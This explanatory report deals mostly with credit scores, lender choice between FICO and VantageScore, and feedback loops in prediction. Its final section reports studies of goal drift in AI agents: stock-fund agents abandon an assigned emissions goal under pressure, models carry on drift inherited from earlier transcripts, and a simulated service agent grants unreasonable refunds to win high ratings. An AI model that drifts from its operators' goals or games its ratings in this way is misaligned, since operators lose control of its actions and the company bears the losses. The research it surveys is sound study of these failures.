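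The safer borrowers leave because VantageScore captures information about risk that Classic FICO misses. Among people with Classic FICO scores of 680–699, the default rate fell from 9.6 percent for those with a VantageScore below 700 to 3.3 percent for those at 780 or above. When lenders had to use Classic FICO, a borrower with a reported score of 690 could have any VantageScore. If lenders always report the higher score, a borrower with a reported 690 has another score of at most 690.

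Under the present rule, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac receive only one of the two scores, and the lender has a reason to choose the one that makes the borrower look safer. They would know more about a borrower's risk if they received both, as FHFA planned in 2022. Classic FICO also loses calibration, even though its formula hasn't changed. The loans that lenders still deliver with it are riskier at a given score, because lenders use the rival score for the safer borrowers. This contradicts the simplest version of performative prediction, in which the same model always produces the same data.

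The higher of the two scores ranks borrowers about as well as Classic FICO does, with an AUC of about 0.71 for each when calculated from the nine bands. But a given number on the higher score corresponds to a higher default rate. People at 700–719 by the higher score default 7.2 percent of the time, about as often as people at 680–699 by Classic FICO. Subtracting 20 points from the higher score matches the default rates to within about half a percentage point from 660 to 779. Fannie Mae's September 9 table made a similar correction, but only for VantageScore loans.

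### What the calculation leaves out

The 30 percent figure is based on the assumption that every lender always uses the higher score. Some lenders may use only one model because it is simpler or cheaper. A lender that used VantageScore for all its loans would have default rates close to those in the VantageScore column of the first table, without the extra 30 percent. The more lenders use only one model, the smaller the real effect will be.

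Every loan in the data was also approved by a lender using Classic FICO. The data therefore leave out people who were refused for a low Classic FICO score. Some of them will now get loans because of their VantageScore, and nobody has a record of how this group repays. They would have a low score on one model and a higher score on the other. Borrowers like that defaulted more often than borrowers with two high scores, so adding this group would probably raise the default rate in a band further.

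The calculation also holds everything else fixed, but borrowers and their brokers may learn which of the two formulas is easier to raise, and lenders may check people less when they can find a score that clears a cutoff. The data begin in 2013, so they include no housing crash. Glowacki and colleagues found that their result held in each year separately and when they removed loans that defaulted during the pandemic.

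FHFA has set a target of September 2028 for the full rollout of a third score, FICO 10T (Liezel Once, *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*, 2026). On July 1, 2026, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published past FICO 10T scores for their loans. Milliman used them that month in *Evaluating lender choice in mortgage credit risk* (Glowacki, Huff and Nunez Magana, 2026), which examines default rates when lenders can pick from all three scores and when only VantageScore and FICO 10T remain. The study also measures how far apart one borrower's scores tend to be.

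That last measurement largely determines how much a third score matters. Adding FICO 10T can raise a borrower's highest score but can't lower it. The average reported score would therefore rise again, by an amount that depends on how often FICO 10T is the highest of the three. FHFA expects to retire Classic FICO eventually, which would leave lenders two scores to choose from, but it has set no date.

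### Whether anyone's risk has changed

In VantageScore's *Mortgage Credit Score Competition vs. the Myth of "Credit Score Gaming"* (2026), the company's chief data scientist, Andrada Pacheco, rejects the criticism. She argues that getting a different number from a second model does not make a borrower more likely to default. "Only the model's measurement of risk changes," she writes, so the claim that choice makes mortgages riskier is circular.

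She is right about the person. The 340,792 borrowers who had 660–679 on Classic FICO and 680–699 on VantageScore defaulted 8.9 percent of the time, and there's no reason to think the reported score alone would have changed that. Milliman's claim, however, is about what a reported score of 680–699 means to the company that guarantees the loan. When lenders can choose between scores, the default rate in every band can rise even though no borrower has become riskier. If the company sets its fee for a band where 7.1 percent of borrowers default, and lenders then fill that band with borrowers who default 9.5 percent of the time, the fee is too low.

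Pacheco proposes calibrating the two models against observed defaults, so that lenders and investors know which VantageScore carries the same risk as a given Classic FICO score. This would correct a general difference between the two scales, but it wouldn't correct for lenders picking between them. Across everyone in the 680–699 band, the two models already have the same default rate, 7.1 percent. But a lender who always picks the higher score would report VantageScore only for people whose Classic FICO score was lower. Among people with a VantageScore in that band, those whose Classic FICO score fell in a lower band defaulted 9.3 percent of the time. Glowacki and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated their analysis with score ranges that VantageScore had proposed as equal in risk.

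Her argument slightly understates the case for choice, because a cheaper loan is easier to repay. The borrower with scores of 690 and 715 might save 0.375 percent of the loan in fees, which is worth about 0.075 percentage points of interest a year over five years. The middle estimate from the South African experiment, adjusted for mortgage payments, implies that this would cut the borrower's chance of default by about 0.2 percentage points. That offsets little of the 2.4-point rise in the band's default rate.

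VantageScore has a stronger argument about prices. It says that FICO's monopoly allowed it to raise the price of its mortgage scores by more than 1,000 percent in recent years, and that Congress passed the 2018 law to bring in competition. But lenders could put pressure on FICO's prices without choosing a score for each loan. For example, FHFA could require each lender to pick one model and use it for all its loans for a year. The lender could still pick the model that suited its customers as a group, but it would have much less room to pick the more favorable score for each customer.

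### Who paid for the studies

Neither the October 2025 paper nor Milliman's summary of its three-score study names a sponsor. However, FICO's *The GSE Data Is Public* discloses that FICO commissioned a separate Milliman comparison of FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, which used the scores published in July 2026. ("GSE" stands for government-sponsored enterprise, meaning Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac.) In that study, FICO 10T's K-S statistic was about 5 percent higher than VantageScore's outside the pandemic years and more than 8 percent higher on the most recent loans.

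FICO draws on both lines of research to argue that risk becomes concentrated when lenders choose a score for each loan. It concludes that the industry should consistently use the most predictive score, which it says is its own. FICO also says that released government documents show FHFA had serious concerns about lenders choosing the score that hides the most risk.

VantageScore, which the three credit bureaus own, replied in *Increasing Mortgage Access for the Creditworthy* (2026) that the commissioned study relied on "a restricted historical borrower dataset" and ignored creditworthy people whom VantageScore's model can identify. That is a fair point about who should get a mortgage, since Classic FICO helped decide who was in the data. It matters less for the accuracy comparison, because leaving out people with low Classic FICO scores probably makes a similar score such as FICO 10T look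 worse than it is.

Knowing which score is more accurate doesn't settle the dispute over letting lenders choose. Lenders gain by taking the higher score whenever the two disagree, and the score bands shift even if one score is much more accurate.

Readers don't have to rely much on Milliman for the October result, because the loan files are public and the calculation is simple. Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. According to Glowacki and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would collect 10 to 13 percent less in guarantee fees under lender choice. Clifford Rossi writes in *Credit Allocation Shifts as a Result of Lender Choice* (2026) that several studies, including his own, found that lender choice could raise credit risk if the two companies did not respond.

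### Raising the price

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could respond by raising their fees, and a second Milliman paper estimates how much they would have to raise them to collect the same total from a given pool of loans. A third, *The impact of "lender choice" on mortgage pricing* (2026), estimates that mortgage rates could rise by 0.125 percentage points or more even without a fee increase, because investors would want compensation for being less sure what a score means. On a $375,000 loan over 30 years at 6 percent, a 0.125-point increase would add $363 a year to the payments.

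Borrowers whose two scores agree would pay the higher rate and gain nothing from the choice. They would be like the qualified applicants in the strategic classification example, who had to spend money once the lender raised its cutoff to allow for gaming. Lenders who had used only Classic FICO would also face fees set for lenders who pick the higher score, and so would have a reason to start picking it too. Milliman's assumption that everyone picks the higher score could become more accurate because the companies had priced for it.

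Higher fees could also drive loans away from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Rossi analyzed about 200,000 loans to see where lenders would get the best price if fees rose. Loans to borrowers scoring from 660 to 740 tended to move to the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency that insures mortgages, and loans to those above 760 tended to move to private investors. Losing borrowers above 760 would leave the two companies with fewer of their safest loans to spread losses over.

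### Evidence from new loans

VantageScore says its score was on more than 20 percent of the mortgages securitized in October 2026, up from 5 percent in September. Rodriguez (2026), in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*, reports that the value of loans with its score rose from $3.5 billion to $9.56 billion while overall mortgage volume fell by 29 percent. The company had put its market share at nearly 8 percent in August, so its figures may not all measure the same thing.

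Fannie Mae's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative* reports that 37 percent of the conventional mortgage applications created in Fannie Mae's software in September included a VantageScore. This is a larger number for a looser measure, since many lenders may have looked at that score and then priced the loan on Classic FICO.

About 15.8 million of the 45.2 million loans in Milliman's data, or 35 percent, were in a higher band by VantageScore than by Classic FICO. If lenders always chose the better price, and today's borrowers resembled those in the data, at least 35 percent of loans would arrive with a VantageScore. The October share was well below that, but October was only a month after the choice opened to every lender.

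The jump followed the common price table, as one would expect if lenders respond to fees. But most lenders couldn't have used VantageScore before September, so the effect of the table is hard to separate from the effect of access. Lenders that have switched to VantageScore for every loan also raise its share, so a high share isn't evidence of picking. Rodriguez reports that several large lenders claim average savings of thousands of dollars per loan for borrowers whose mortgages used VantageScore. Savings that large look more like picking, but the figures come from the company and the lenders.

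Researchers wouldn't have to wait for defaults to find out how often lenders pick the higher score. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have published Classic FICO, VantageScore and FICO 10T scores for loans they acquired through September 2025. If they do the same for loans from 2026, anyone could count how often the reported score was the higher one.

Testing the forecast about defaults will take longer. Fannie Mae (2026) planned to add VantageScore to its public loan performance data from the October 2026 update, though new loans appear there only after a lag. Freddie Mac's *Purchase and Securitization of VantageScore® 4.0 Loans* (2026) says investors will also learn which model each loan used. Loans from October 2026 will have one year of payment history in late 2027 and two years, the period score makers normally use, in late 2028.

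The obvious comparison, between VantageScore loans and Classic FICO loans in the same band, would be misleading because lenders' choice of score made both groups riskier. In Milliman's figures for the 680–699 band, the loans that entered on their VantageScores defaulted 9.3 percent of the time and the loans that stayed defaulted 9.6 percent of the time. A researcher who saw so small a difference might conclude that the choice was harmless.

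A better test would compare lenders who mix the two models with lenders who use one model for every loan, looking at loans from the same months and the same score band. If the forecast is right and the mixing lenders nearly always take the higher score, their loans at 680–699 should default about a third more often. The comparison would be imperfect because the two kinds of lender may differ in other ways that affect defaults. The results may also come too late to guide the present rule. FICO 10T is due to be fully available by the time the first two-year records are complete, and lenders may then be choosing from a different set of scores.

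## Redesigning scores after people adapt, and whether the process settles

Until 2026, lenders who sold mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had used the same Classic FICO formulas for about two decades, while card issuers and car lenders moved to newer versions. Fair Isaac designed one of these, FICO 08, partly to stop a form of gaming, so its history is useful to compare with the retraining that Perdomo and colleagues described.

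### Dropping authorized users, then restoring them

Fair Isaac announced FICO 08 in May 2007. According to Inman's *Fair Isaac ignore authorized user credit card accounts* (2007), the company hoped it would be 5 to 15 percent more predictive, with the biggest gains on new accounts, subprime borrowers and people with short records. By then, companies were selling authorized-user status on strangers' credit cards, which could raise the score of someone with a short record by a hundred points. In June, Fair Isaac said it would leave all authorized-user accounts out of the new formula to protect lenders from this practice.

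In the theory, a builder responds to gaming by refitting the score. Once enough people rent a place on a stranger's account, being on someone else's account predicts repayment less well, and the new fit gives it less weight. Fair Isaac acted before that happened because major lenders were worried about the rental services, it told American Banker for *Crackdown on piggybacking creates unintentional woes*. Tom Quinn, who ran the company's scoring business, told the journalist Truong Mellor that no data showed how common the practice was. A refit would probably have changed little, because genuine spouses and children must have far outnumbered paying strangers.

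Those spouses and children lost out too. Fair Isaac (2008) estimated that more than 50 million Americans were legitimate authorized users. American Banker's *Fair Isaac To Keep Authorized Card Account Users In FICO 08* (2008) reported that lenders had also told the company that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act required them to consider such accounts, especially for spouses. On July 31, 2008, shortly before the planned release, Fair Isaac announced that FICO 08 would count the accounts after all, with a safeguard against tampering.

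Quinn did not explain how the safeguard works or give figures on how well it works. Card issuers don't tell the credit bureaus how an authorized user is related to the cardholder, so the formula must rely on other signs. American Banker's *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update* reported that authorized-user accounts would now raise scores much less than in older versions, where the gain could reach 400 points. That must have been an extreme case, since Avery and colleagues simulated an average gain of about 35 points.

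John Ulzheimer, a former Fair Isaac manager, blamed the card issuers, who could have asked each authorized user about their relationship to the cardholder. Score makers could then have distinguished a cardholder's daughter from someone who had paid to be added to the account. Perdomo and colleagues assume a builder who controls both the model and the data collection and can pick any parameters in a given range. But Fair Isaac depended on other companies for its data, and its clients' legal duties limited which formulas it could sell them.

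### Payment trends and newer data

Features can also become less predictive without gaming. Quinn said that applications for credit had become a weaker sign of risk since the late 1980s, when Fair Isaac first built the FICO score, because borrowing had become so common. Many people had also started paying for everything by card to earn rewards, so a high balance could belong to someone who cleared it every month or to someone getting deeper into debt.

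FICO 10T, announced in 2020 (the T stands for "trended"), addresses this by using how a person's balances and payments changed over the previous two years or more. Suppose two people each owe $4,600 on a card, but a year ago one owed $1,000 and the other $9,000. Classic FICO uses the latest balance, so it can't tell them apart by their balances, but FICO 10T can.

Scoring payment trends may also make gaming harder. Paying off a card for one month leaves most of a two-year record unchanged, and a borrower who keeps her balance low for two years has probably reduced her risk. But someone who clears a card just before applying for a mortgage also creates a falling trend, which could help her score. How much this helps would depend on weights that FICO keeps secret.

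VantageScore released its own redesign in July 2026. According to *VantageScore 5.0 launches as new tri-bureau credit score* (Wolak, 2026), the company fitted the formula to data from after 2020 and says it predicts up to 9 percent better than VantageScore 3.0 for car loans and unsecured lending. That figure is the best case, and the comparison is with a much older version.

Newer data should help a score account for lasting changes, such as higher car prices. But data from after 2020 also cover the period of pandemic relief, when many scores rose without a matching fall in risk. A formula fitted partly to that period could give recent payment history too little weight now that the relief has ended.

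### Why mortgage lending kept the old formula

A card issuer can switch to a new score on its own, and Fair Isaac tried to make switching easy. TransUnion's *Fair Isaac introduces newest most predictive FICO score to market* stressed that FICO 08 kept the 300–850 range, the codes for explaining a low score and the minimum requirements for having a score.

A mortgage lender couldn't switch to the new score alone, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would not have accepted it. They had built Classic FICO into their requirements and fee tables, and investors had years of repayment records sorted by it. Nobody could price a loan by a new score without knowing how past borrowers with that score had repaid, so Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had to calculate the new score for old loans. *Fannie, Freddie release FICO 10T historical data* (Finkelstein, 2026) described the July 2026 release of those scores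 as another milestone in replacing Classic FICO.

If FHFA meets its target, the replacement will have taken ten years, from the 2018 law to the full use of FICO 10T. The maker of VantageScore 4.0 had already released 5.0 by the time 4.0 became available to all approved lenders in September 2026.

Classic FICO is older than FICO 08, so it has no safeguard against rented accounts. Because of the delay, someone who bought authorized-user status could still raise her mortgage score years after Fair Isaac had dealt with the problem in FICO 08, unless the lender noticed.

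The coin example from earlier can show how slow adoption affects a feedback loop. Suppose that in each round the score maker refits, but only a share s of lenders switch to the new version, and that borrowers respond to the average of the versions in use. If g is the feedback gain, the distance to the stable model shrinks in each round by the factor

1 − s(1 − g)

The table shows how many rounds it takes for the distance from the settling point to shrink to a thousandth of its starting value. The first three gains are the estimates for car loan prices at a moderate or strong response. The last is for an invented loop in which lenders overcorrect, helping high-risk borrowers so much that the forecasts swing too far the other way.

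| Feedback gain | Rounds if every lender switches each time | Rounds if a quarter switch each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 4 | 29 |
| 0.38 | 8 | 42 |
| 0.83 | 38 | 160 |
| −1.5 | Never settles | 8 |

Slow adoption makes an ordinary loop settle much more slowly, but it can steady one that overcorrects. The stable model is the same whether adoption is fast or slow. In mortgage lending, the adoption rate s was zero for about twenty years, so the loop never ran. Classic FICO didn't change in that time, but this doesn't show it was stable in the theory's sense, because nobody was refitting it for mortgages.

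### Simulations on credit data

Because the real market offers so little retraining to study, researchers have simulated it, as Perdomo and colleagues did in their original paper. Three papers from 2026 extend the idea. Lee and Zrnic add outside events, Valdrighi and colleagues add missing outcomes, and *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro) studies the margin of error around a prediction. All four papers combine real credit data with a response that the researchers made up.

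| Study | Real data | Assumed response |
|---|---|---|
| Perdomo and colleagues | 18,357 credit records from a contest on Kaggle, a data science site | Everyone shifts three of ten characteristics by an amount that depends on the model |
| Lee and Zrnic | Averages and spreads from 1,500 records in a set of 30,000 card holders | The same kind of shift, mixed with a group that doesn't respond |
| Valdrighi and colleagues | FICO scores of Black and white borrowers, and repayment rates by score | Scores rise for good risks and fall for bad ones after each round of lending |
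| Mahrous and Di Pietro | Borrower characteristics from the same Kaggle contest | Borrowers alter their characteristics, with a strength that the researchers vary |

In Perdomo and colleagues' simulation, borrowers could change the share of their credit lines in use, their number of open lines and their number of real estate loans. Each characteristic x became

x′ = x − εθ

where θ is the model's weight on it and ε is larger when changes are cheaper. The characteristics all have a standard deviation of one. If ε is 1 and the weight on card use is 0.5, every borrower cuts card use by half a standard deviation. Whether each person defaulted stayed as it was in the records.

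Retraining settled in a few rounds when people's response to the score (ε) was small and failed to settle when it was large. The convergence theorem covered only the smallest response tested, ε = 0.01, but retraining also settled for some larger ones.

This response is unrealistic because every borrower moves by the same amount. A logistic regression therefore ranks them in the same order before and after they move, whatever its weights, so gaming in the simulation can worsen calibration but cannot change the ranking. In the Nairobi experiment, some people could change their behavior much more easily than others, and those differences put borrowers in the wrong order.

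Lee and Zrnic also shift everyone equally, but mix in a second group of people who ignore the model. They measured how much worse retraining did than the stable model of each round. When the second group changed at random every round, retraining did better the faster that group's share shrank, but when the group never changed, retraining did better the larger its share, because people who don't respond make the process more stable. Both effects seem likely in credit. Many borrowers pay no attention to their scores, and house prices and relief programs change the data for reasons unrelated to scores. Lee and Zrnic also proved a limit on how far an outside change can move the stable model. The limit is higher when people respond more strongly, so a shock could do more damage to a score that people react to.

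Valdrighi and colleagues assume nearly the opposite of Perdomo and colleagues about repayment. They keep the repayment rate at each score fixed, so someone who gains points really has become a better risk. In each round, applicants with a better than even chance of repaying gain points and those with a worse chance lose them, and the change is larger for people whom the model rates highly. The lender sees repayment only for the applicants it accepts. Over 400 rounds with 100,000 applicants each, a lender that refitted its model on accepted applicants alone ended up further from the stable model than one that allowed for the missing outcomes.

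The better method estimates a range for each refused applicant's chance of repaying. Suppose that 90 percent of people at 620 repay, and that the repayment rate can't change by more than 0.2 percentage points for each point of score. Someone refused at 600 would then have had between an 86 and a 94 percent chance of repaying. The lender fits its model to the worst case within that range. But the lender can't learn the 0.2 limit from accepted applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues mostly assumed that it was known. In one test they estimated it by accepting a few applicants at random, which in real lending would mean making some loans that the lender expects to lose money on.

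Mahrous and Di Pietro ask how far a lender can trust a margin of error. The standard method, conformal prediction, sets aside some recent cases and finds the margin that would have covered 90 percent of them. The margin can fail if people then respond to the model. Mahrous and Di Pietro proved that if the response is too strong, no amount of data can guarantee a useful margin. When L, their measure of the response, is below one, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to

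1 ÷ (1 − L)²

For the coin, L is the feedback gain. At the car loan estimates of 0.13 and 0.38, a lender would need roughly 1.3 and 2.6 times as much data as it would without feedback, and at 0.83 about 35 times as much. In a simulation on credit data, the standard margin covered well under 90 percent of cases once borrowers manipulated their records strongly. Refitting first and then setting the margin with fresh data kept coverage close to 90 percent, but the margins were wider.

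These simulations are good tests of whether a method would work if borrowers behaved as assumed, and using real records guards against methods that only work on clean synthetic data. But the borrowers in the records never reacted to any of these models, so someone could double ε, or reverse its sign, without contradicting the Kaggle data. The results don't show how strongly American borrowers respond, or whether their response has the form the theory needs.

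*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to detect changes caused by a model's own predictions. The researchers knew of no dataset in which anyone had detected such changes. In their method, the model's user temporarily assigns predictions by a fixed pattern instead of using the model's, then switches to another pattern and checks whether some kinds of cases became more common. The method worked on artificial data, with false alarms in up to 20 percent of runs, and did better when each pattern lasted longer. A lender using it would have to approve and refuse people by pattern and wait a year or two before each switch. The experiments in South Africa and at Sallie Mae come closest to this, but they randomized interest rates and emails, not the formula.

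### Where the record departs from the theory

Perdomo and colleagues' theory has one decision maker, but American credit has thousands of lenders, as well as companies that buy loans and companies that make scores. In a multi-player version of the theory, each lender's data depend on everyone's models, so the distribution map becomes D(θ₁, θ₂, …, θₙ). A stable point is a set of models, each the best fit given all the others.

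A lender that changes only its own model can underestimate how strongly borrowers respond when the whole market changes. Suppose borrowers respond to the average of all lenders' models with a gain of 0.38, and one lender has 5 percent of the market. If only that lender changes its model, it will measure a gain of about 0.02 and conclude that feedback hardly matters. If all lenders make the same change, the gain is 0.38. The common 620 cutoff was this kind of change, because so many lenders adopted it at about the same time.

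Participants can also change what the scores from someone else's model mean. For example, lenders change what a Classic FICO score means if they report a VantageScore for every borrower VantageScore favors.

The theory also assumes that people respond in the same way whenever a model is in use. Authorized-user accounts are a counterexample. Fair Isaac had counted them since the late 1980s, but companies began selling them on a large scale only around 2007, about twenty years later.

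The stateful version of the theory, in which new data depend on the previous data as well as the model, can describe slow learning. If a share s of the remaining response happens between refits, the coin settles on the same stable model, at the rate given by the slow adoption formula. But borrowers and lenders don't always move steadily toward one level. At Sallie Mae, the drop in late payments faded within two years, while the gain in scores lasted. During the housing boom, lenders seem to have checked borrowers less each year as they sold more loans.

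Valdrighi and colleagues note that accepting everyone above a threshold can break the assumption that similar models produce similar data. The jump in loans and defaults at a credit score of 620 is a real example. The assumption that the builder sees every outcome fails most clearly for mortgages, since lenders now make so few of these loans to people with low scores.

### Choosing features that survive manipulation

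Score makers could avoid some of this by choosing features that borrowers can't usefully fake. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, study the problem as a game in which one side publishes a prediction formula and the other then changes some of the inputs. Their example is a car insurer whose formula uses a car's color and its safety features. Both are correlated with claims, so a driver can get a cheaper policy by changing either one, but only adding safety features reduces accidents.

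The cautious choice is to predict an outcome using only its causes. Kühne and colleagues prove that a larger set of inputs, the "stable blanket," does at least as well in two common cases: when the other side wants the predictions to fail, and when it wants a more favorable prediction and has to spend effort to change the inputs. The stable blanket adds some consequences of the outcome, as long as the other side can't tamper with them or with any step in the causal chain from the outcome to them. It also adds the other causes of those consequences.

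An authorized-user account is a lot like the car's color. People whose parents have an old, well-managed card are probably lower risk, but buying a place on a stranger's card doesn't lower anyone's risk. By this reasoning, Fair Isaac was right to drop the accounts in 2007.

But Kühne and colleagues also show that dropping everything manipulable can be a mistake. In one example, the outcome is a coin flip and one clue matches it, but the other side can change another input to make the clue wrong up to, say, one time in ten. The stable blanket is empty, so the cautious formula always predicts 50 percent and has an average squared error of 0.25. A formula that uses the clue has an error of at most 0.09, whatever the other side does. Authorized-user accounts seem similar. Most are genuine, and they are most informative about people with short records. Giving them less weight, as Fair Isaac did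 in 2008, may well have been better than dropping them.

Kühne and colleagues also offer a method for cases where nobody knows what causes what. It looks for features whose relation to the outcome stays the same across several settings, such as different years or states. They tested it on simulated data and on a laboratory light tunnel, where the other side could shift predictions much only when the formula used every input. Nobody has tried the method on borrowers, and it would have trouble with new kinds of gaming. In credit records from before companies began renting out accounts, it could have found authorized-user accounts reliable.

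### Verdicts on the five claims

1. Deploying a model shifts the data: supported. Lenders made about a third more loans just above 620 than just below it, and sending borrowers their own scores reduced late payments. The average effect on repayment is probably modest, since the middle estimates of the feedback gain from prices were 0.04 for mortgages and 0.13 to 0.38 for car loans.

2. Similar models produce similar data: contradicted near cutoffs. A single point of score changed how carefully lenders checked an applicant, and the default rate jumped by more than three percentage points at 620. The claim may still hold for the population as a whole, because few people score at any one number. Nobody has compared lenders' overall data under two slightly different formulas or cutoffs.

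3. Retraining settles when responses are weak: untested. All the estimated gains are below one, so prices alone should not stop the process from settling. But the formulas are secret, and outsiders can't check whether each new version changes less than the one before. Quinn said that the main criteria in FICO scores had stayed fairly stable for twenty years, which would be true if retraining had settled and also if borrowers hardly reacted. The switch to FICO 10T will be the first refit of FICO's mortgage score in about two decades, but lenders' freedom to choose between scores will make its effects hard to read.

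4. A settled model can be a poor one: untested. Albanesi and Vamossy's more accurate model shows that score makers had room to improve, but we don't know how it would do once people adapted to it. Mortgage lenders kept Classic FICO because replacing it was hard, which is a different problem from retraining that settles on a bad model.

5. The same model always produces the same data, whatever came before: contradicted. A default model fitted to subprime loans from 1997 to 2000 predicted too few defaults on loans made in the next few years, even though house prices were rising. The late growth of the market in authorized-user accounts points the same way.

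## Goal drift and feedback in deployed AI agents

Classic FICO stayed the same for two decades while borrowers and lenders adapted to it. An AI agent can itself change because of what it did earlier, sometimes overnight. An agent is a program in which a language model (software that has learned to continue text) carries out a task by reading its instructions, using a tool such as a search engine or trading system, reading the result and picking the next step.

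An adaptive agent is one whose later behavior depends on data that its earlier behavior helped produce. This can happen when developers retrain the model on records of its own work, or when the agent writes notes and reads them in later sessions. Even without retraining or notes, an agent's earlier actions accumulate during a long job in its context, the text the model reads before each step. By this definition, a chatbot that starts every conversation from scratch is adaptive only within a long conversation.

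### Data shift, a broken measure and goal drift

An adaptive agent can start behaving differently for at least three reasons. Its actions may have changed the data it learns from, which is a data shift. The measure its operators use may no longer track what it was meant to measure. Only the third reason is goal drift, in which the agent stops pursuing the goal its operators gave it.

*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of data shift. It studies a router that sends each question to either the fast or the slow mode of a small language model. For each question, the router picks a mode at random five times, with odds that depend on the question, and a fixed formula scores the five answers. The mode behind the best answer becomes the "correct" label for that question, and the researchers refit the router to those labels. A router that picks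 the slow mode more often gives that mode more chances to produce the best answer, so the labels change even though the questions and the router's job don't. Fybish and Susnjak call this kind of data shift a concept shift, because the link between inputs and outcomes changes.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated customer service agent that kept records of past cases and the ratings customers gave. Its behavior was safe for more than 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began giving refunds to get high ratings. The agent sought good ratings throughout, but a high rating, which had been a sign of good service, could now also mean that the agent had given away the company's money. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable when it is used as a target.

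In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) set out to measure goal drift. They told agents managing a stock fund to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in it. Under pressure, the agents put some of the money into profitable companies with high emissions.

Comparing an agent's score on the operators' measure with an independent check on what the measure stands for helps to tell these changes apart. When the stock agent drifts, the fund's emissions rise, so operators can see the failure in their own measure. The service agent's ratings can stay high while the company loses money. The router's average score, which counts correct answers and subtracts a little for length, rose from 0.483 to 0.500, and nothing got worse. An operator would want to restore the stock agent's instructions, find a better measure for the service agent, and perhaps leave the router alone.

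*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "goal drift" differently, for any case where a temporary subgoal displaces the overall task. In one example, an agent that checks its teammates' answers rejects correct ones because its role is to admit only answers beyond doubt. The team has drifted from its goal, although the checking agent is still doing its own job. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that there is no agreed test for telling goal drift from acceptable adaptation, such as a change of priorities after new intelligence arrives.

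### A stock fund under pressure

Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in a simulation where each step was one quarter of trading. The agents had to choose between stocks that served profit and stocks that served low emissions. The researchers compared the share of the budget that each agent invested in stocks fitting its assigned goal with and without pressure. An agent that invested 80 percent of its budget in such stocks without pressure and 60 percent under pressure got a drift score of 0.2. They repeated each test 20 times with different stocks and messages.

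For 30 quarters, the agents received emails from unhappy investors and news of rivals doing better, but they were never told to change goals. When their own instructions only stated the goal, every model drifted. Drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents with the emissions goal and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents with the profit goal. Adding a few sentences to the instructions, including a reminder that this was the agent's "one and only goal," nearly eliminated the drift.

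In the profit version with the plainer instructions, the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. The messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train these models to show. Part of this drift may be a reasonable reading of vague instructions, since an agent that receives many worried emails from stakeholders might infer that its employer's wishes have changed. The runs with strict instructions are therefore better evidence of goal drift.

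In a second, harder test, the strict instructions told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to minimizing emissions. The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it failed to sell a few it already held. All the models drifted more by keeping stocks they should have sold than by buying the wrong ones, so an overseer who checked only purchases would miss much of the problem.

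Arike and colleagues then tested what caused the drift. In one variation they replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length, and most models drifted much less. In another they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings. Drift increased as the random strings accumulated, and it tended to increase most in the models that had drifted most before. The agents therefore seem to have been continuing the pattern of their own earlier actions, which would make the context a feedback loop. Most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

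### Newer models and longer runs

In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the stock test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. With strict instructions to maximize profit, every model except the older GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure.

The researchers then gave the newer models a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and had them run the fund for ten more quarters. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble bringing the fund back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered. If a business lets one agent take over another's work, a model that passes the ordinary test can still pick up drift from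 a weaker model.

When the inherited transcript included a 32-quarter temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift. Most of the other models invested new money in the right stocks but kept their old ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions explicitly covered the whole budget, though it could be poor execution rather than a change of goal. In a related test, GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when told explicitly that existing holdings counted, so some measured drift comes from ambiguous instructions.

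In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the agent's instructions from profit to low emissions partway through, without sending a message about the change. Qwen3 and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The record of their earlier actions seems to have influenced them more than their current instructions did.

Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room, where the agent's goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Patients died during the simulation, and messages urged the agent to treat the sickest first. Most models stuck to the assigned goal, and most returned to it when they continued a transcript in which the agent was drifting. Drift in this test meant treating the sickest patients first, so a low drift score is evidence of obedience rather than good behavior. The researchers also warn that an agent that resists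 drift may be harder to correct if its goal is a bad one.

They tested no models released in 2026, and later models may do better. Their runs were also short. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business with runs of more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" and rarely recovered. The meltdowns didn't coincide with the context filling up. The survey also describes a cause of drift that short tests can't reveal. An agent on a long job has to compress its history to make room, and the summary can silently omit a rule the agent was supposed to follow.

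### Agents that keep notes

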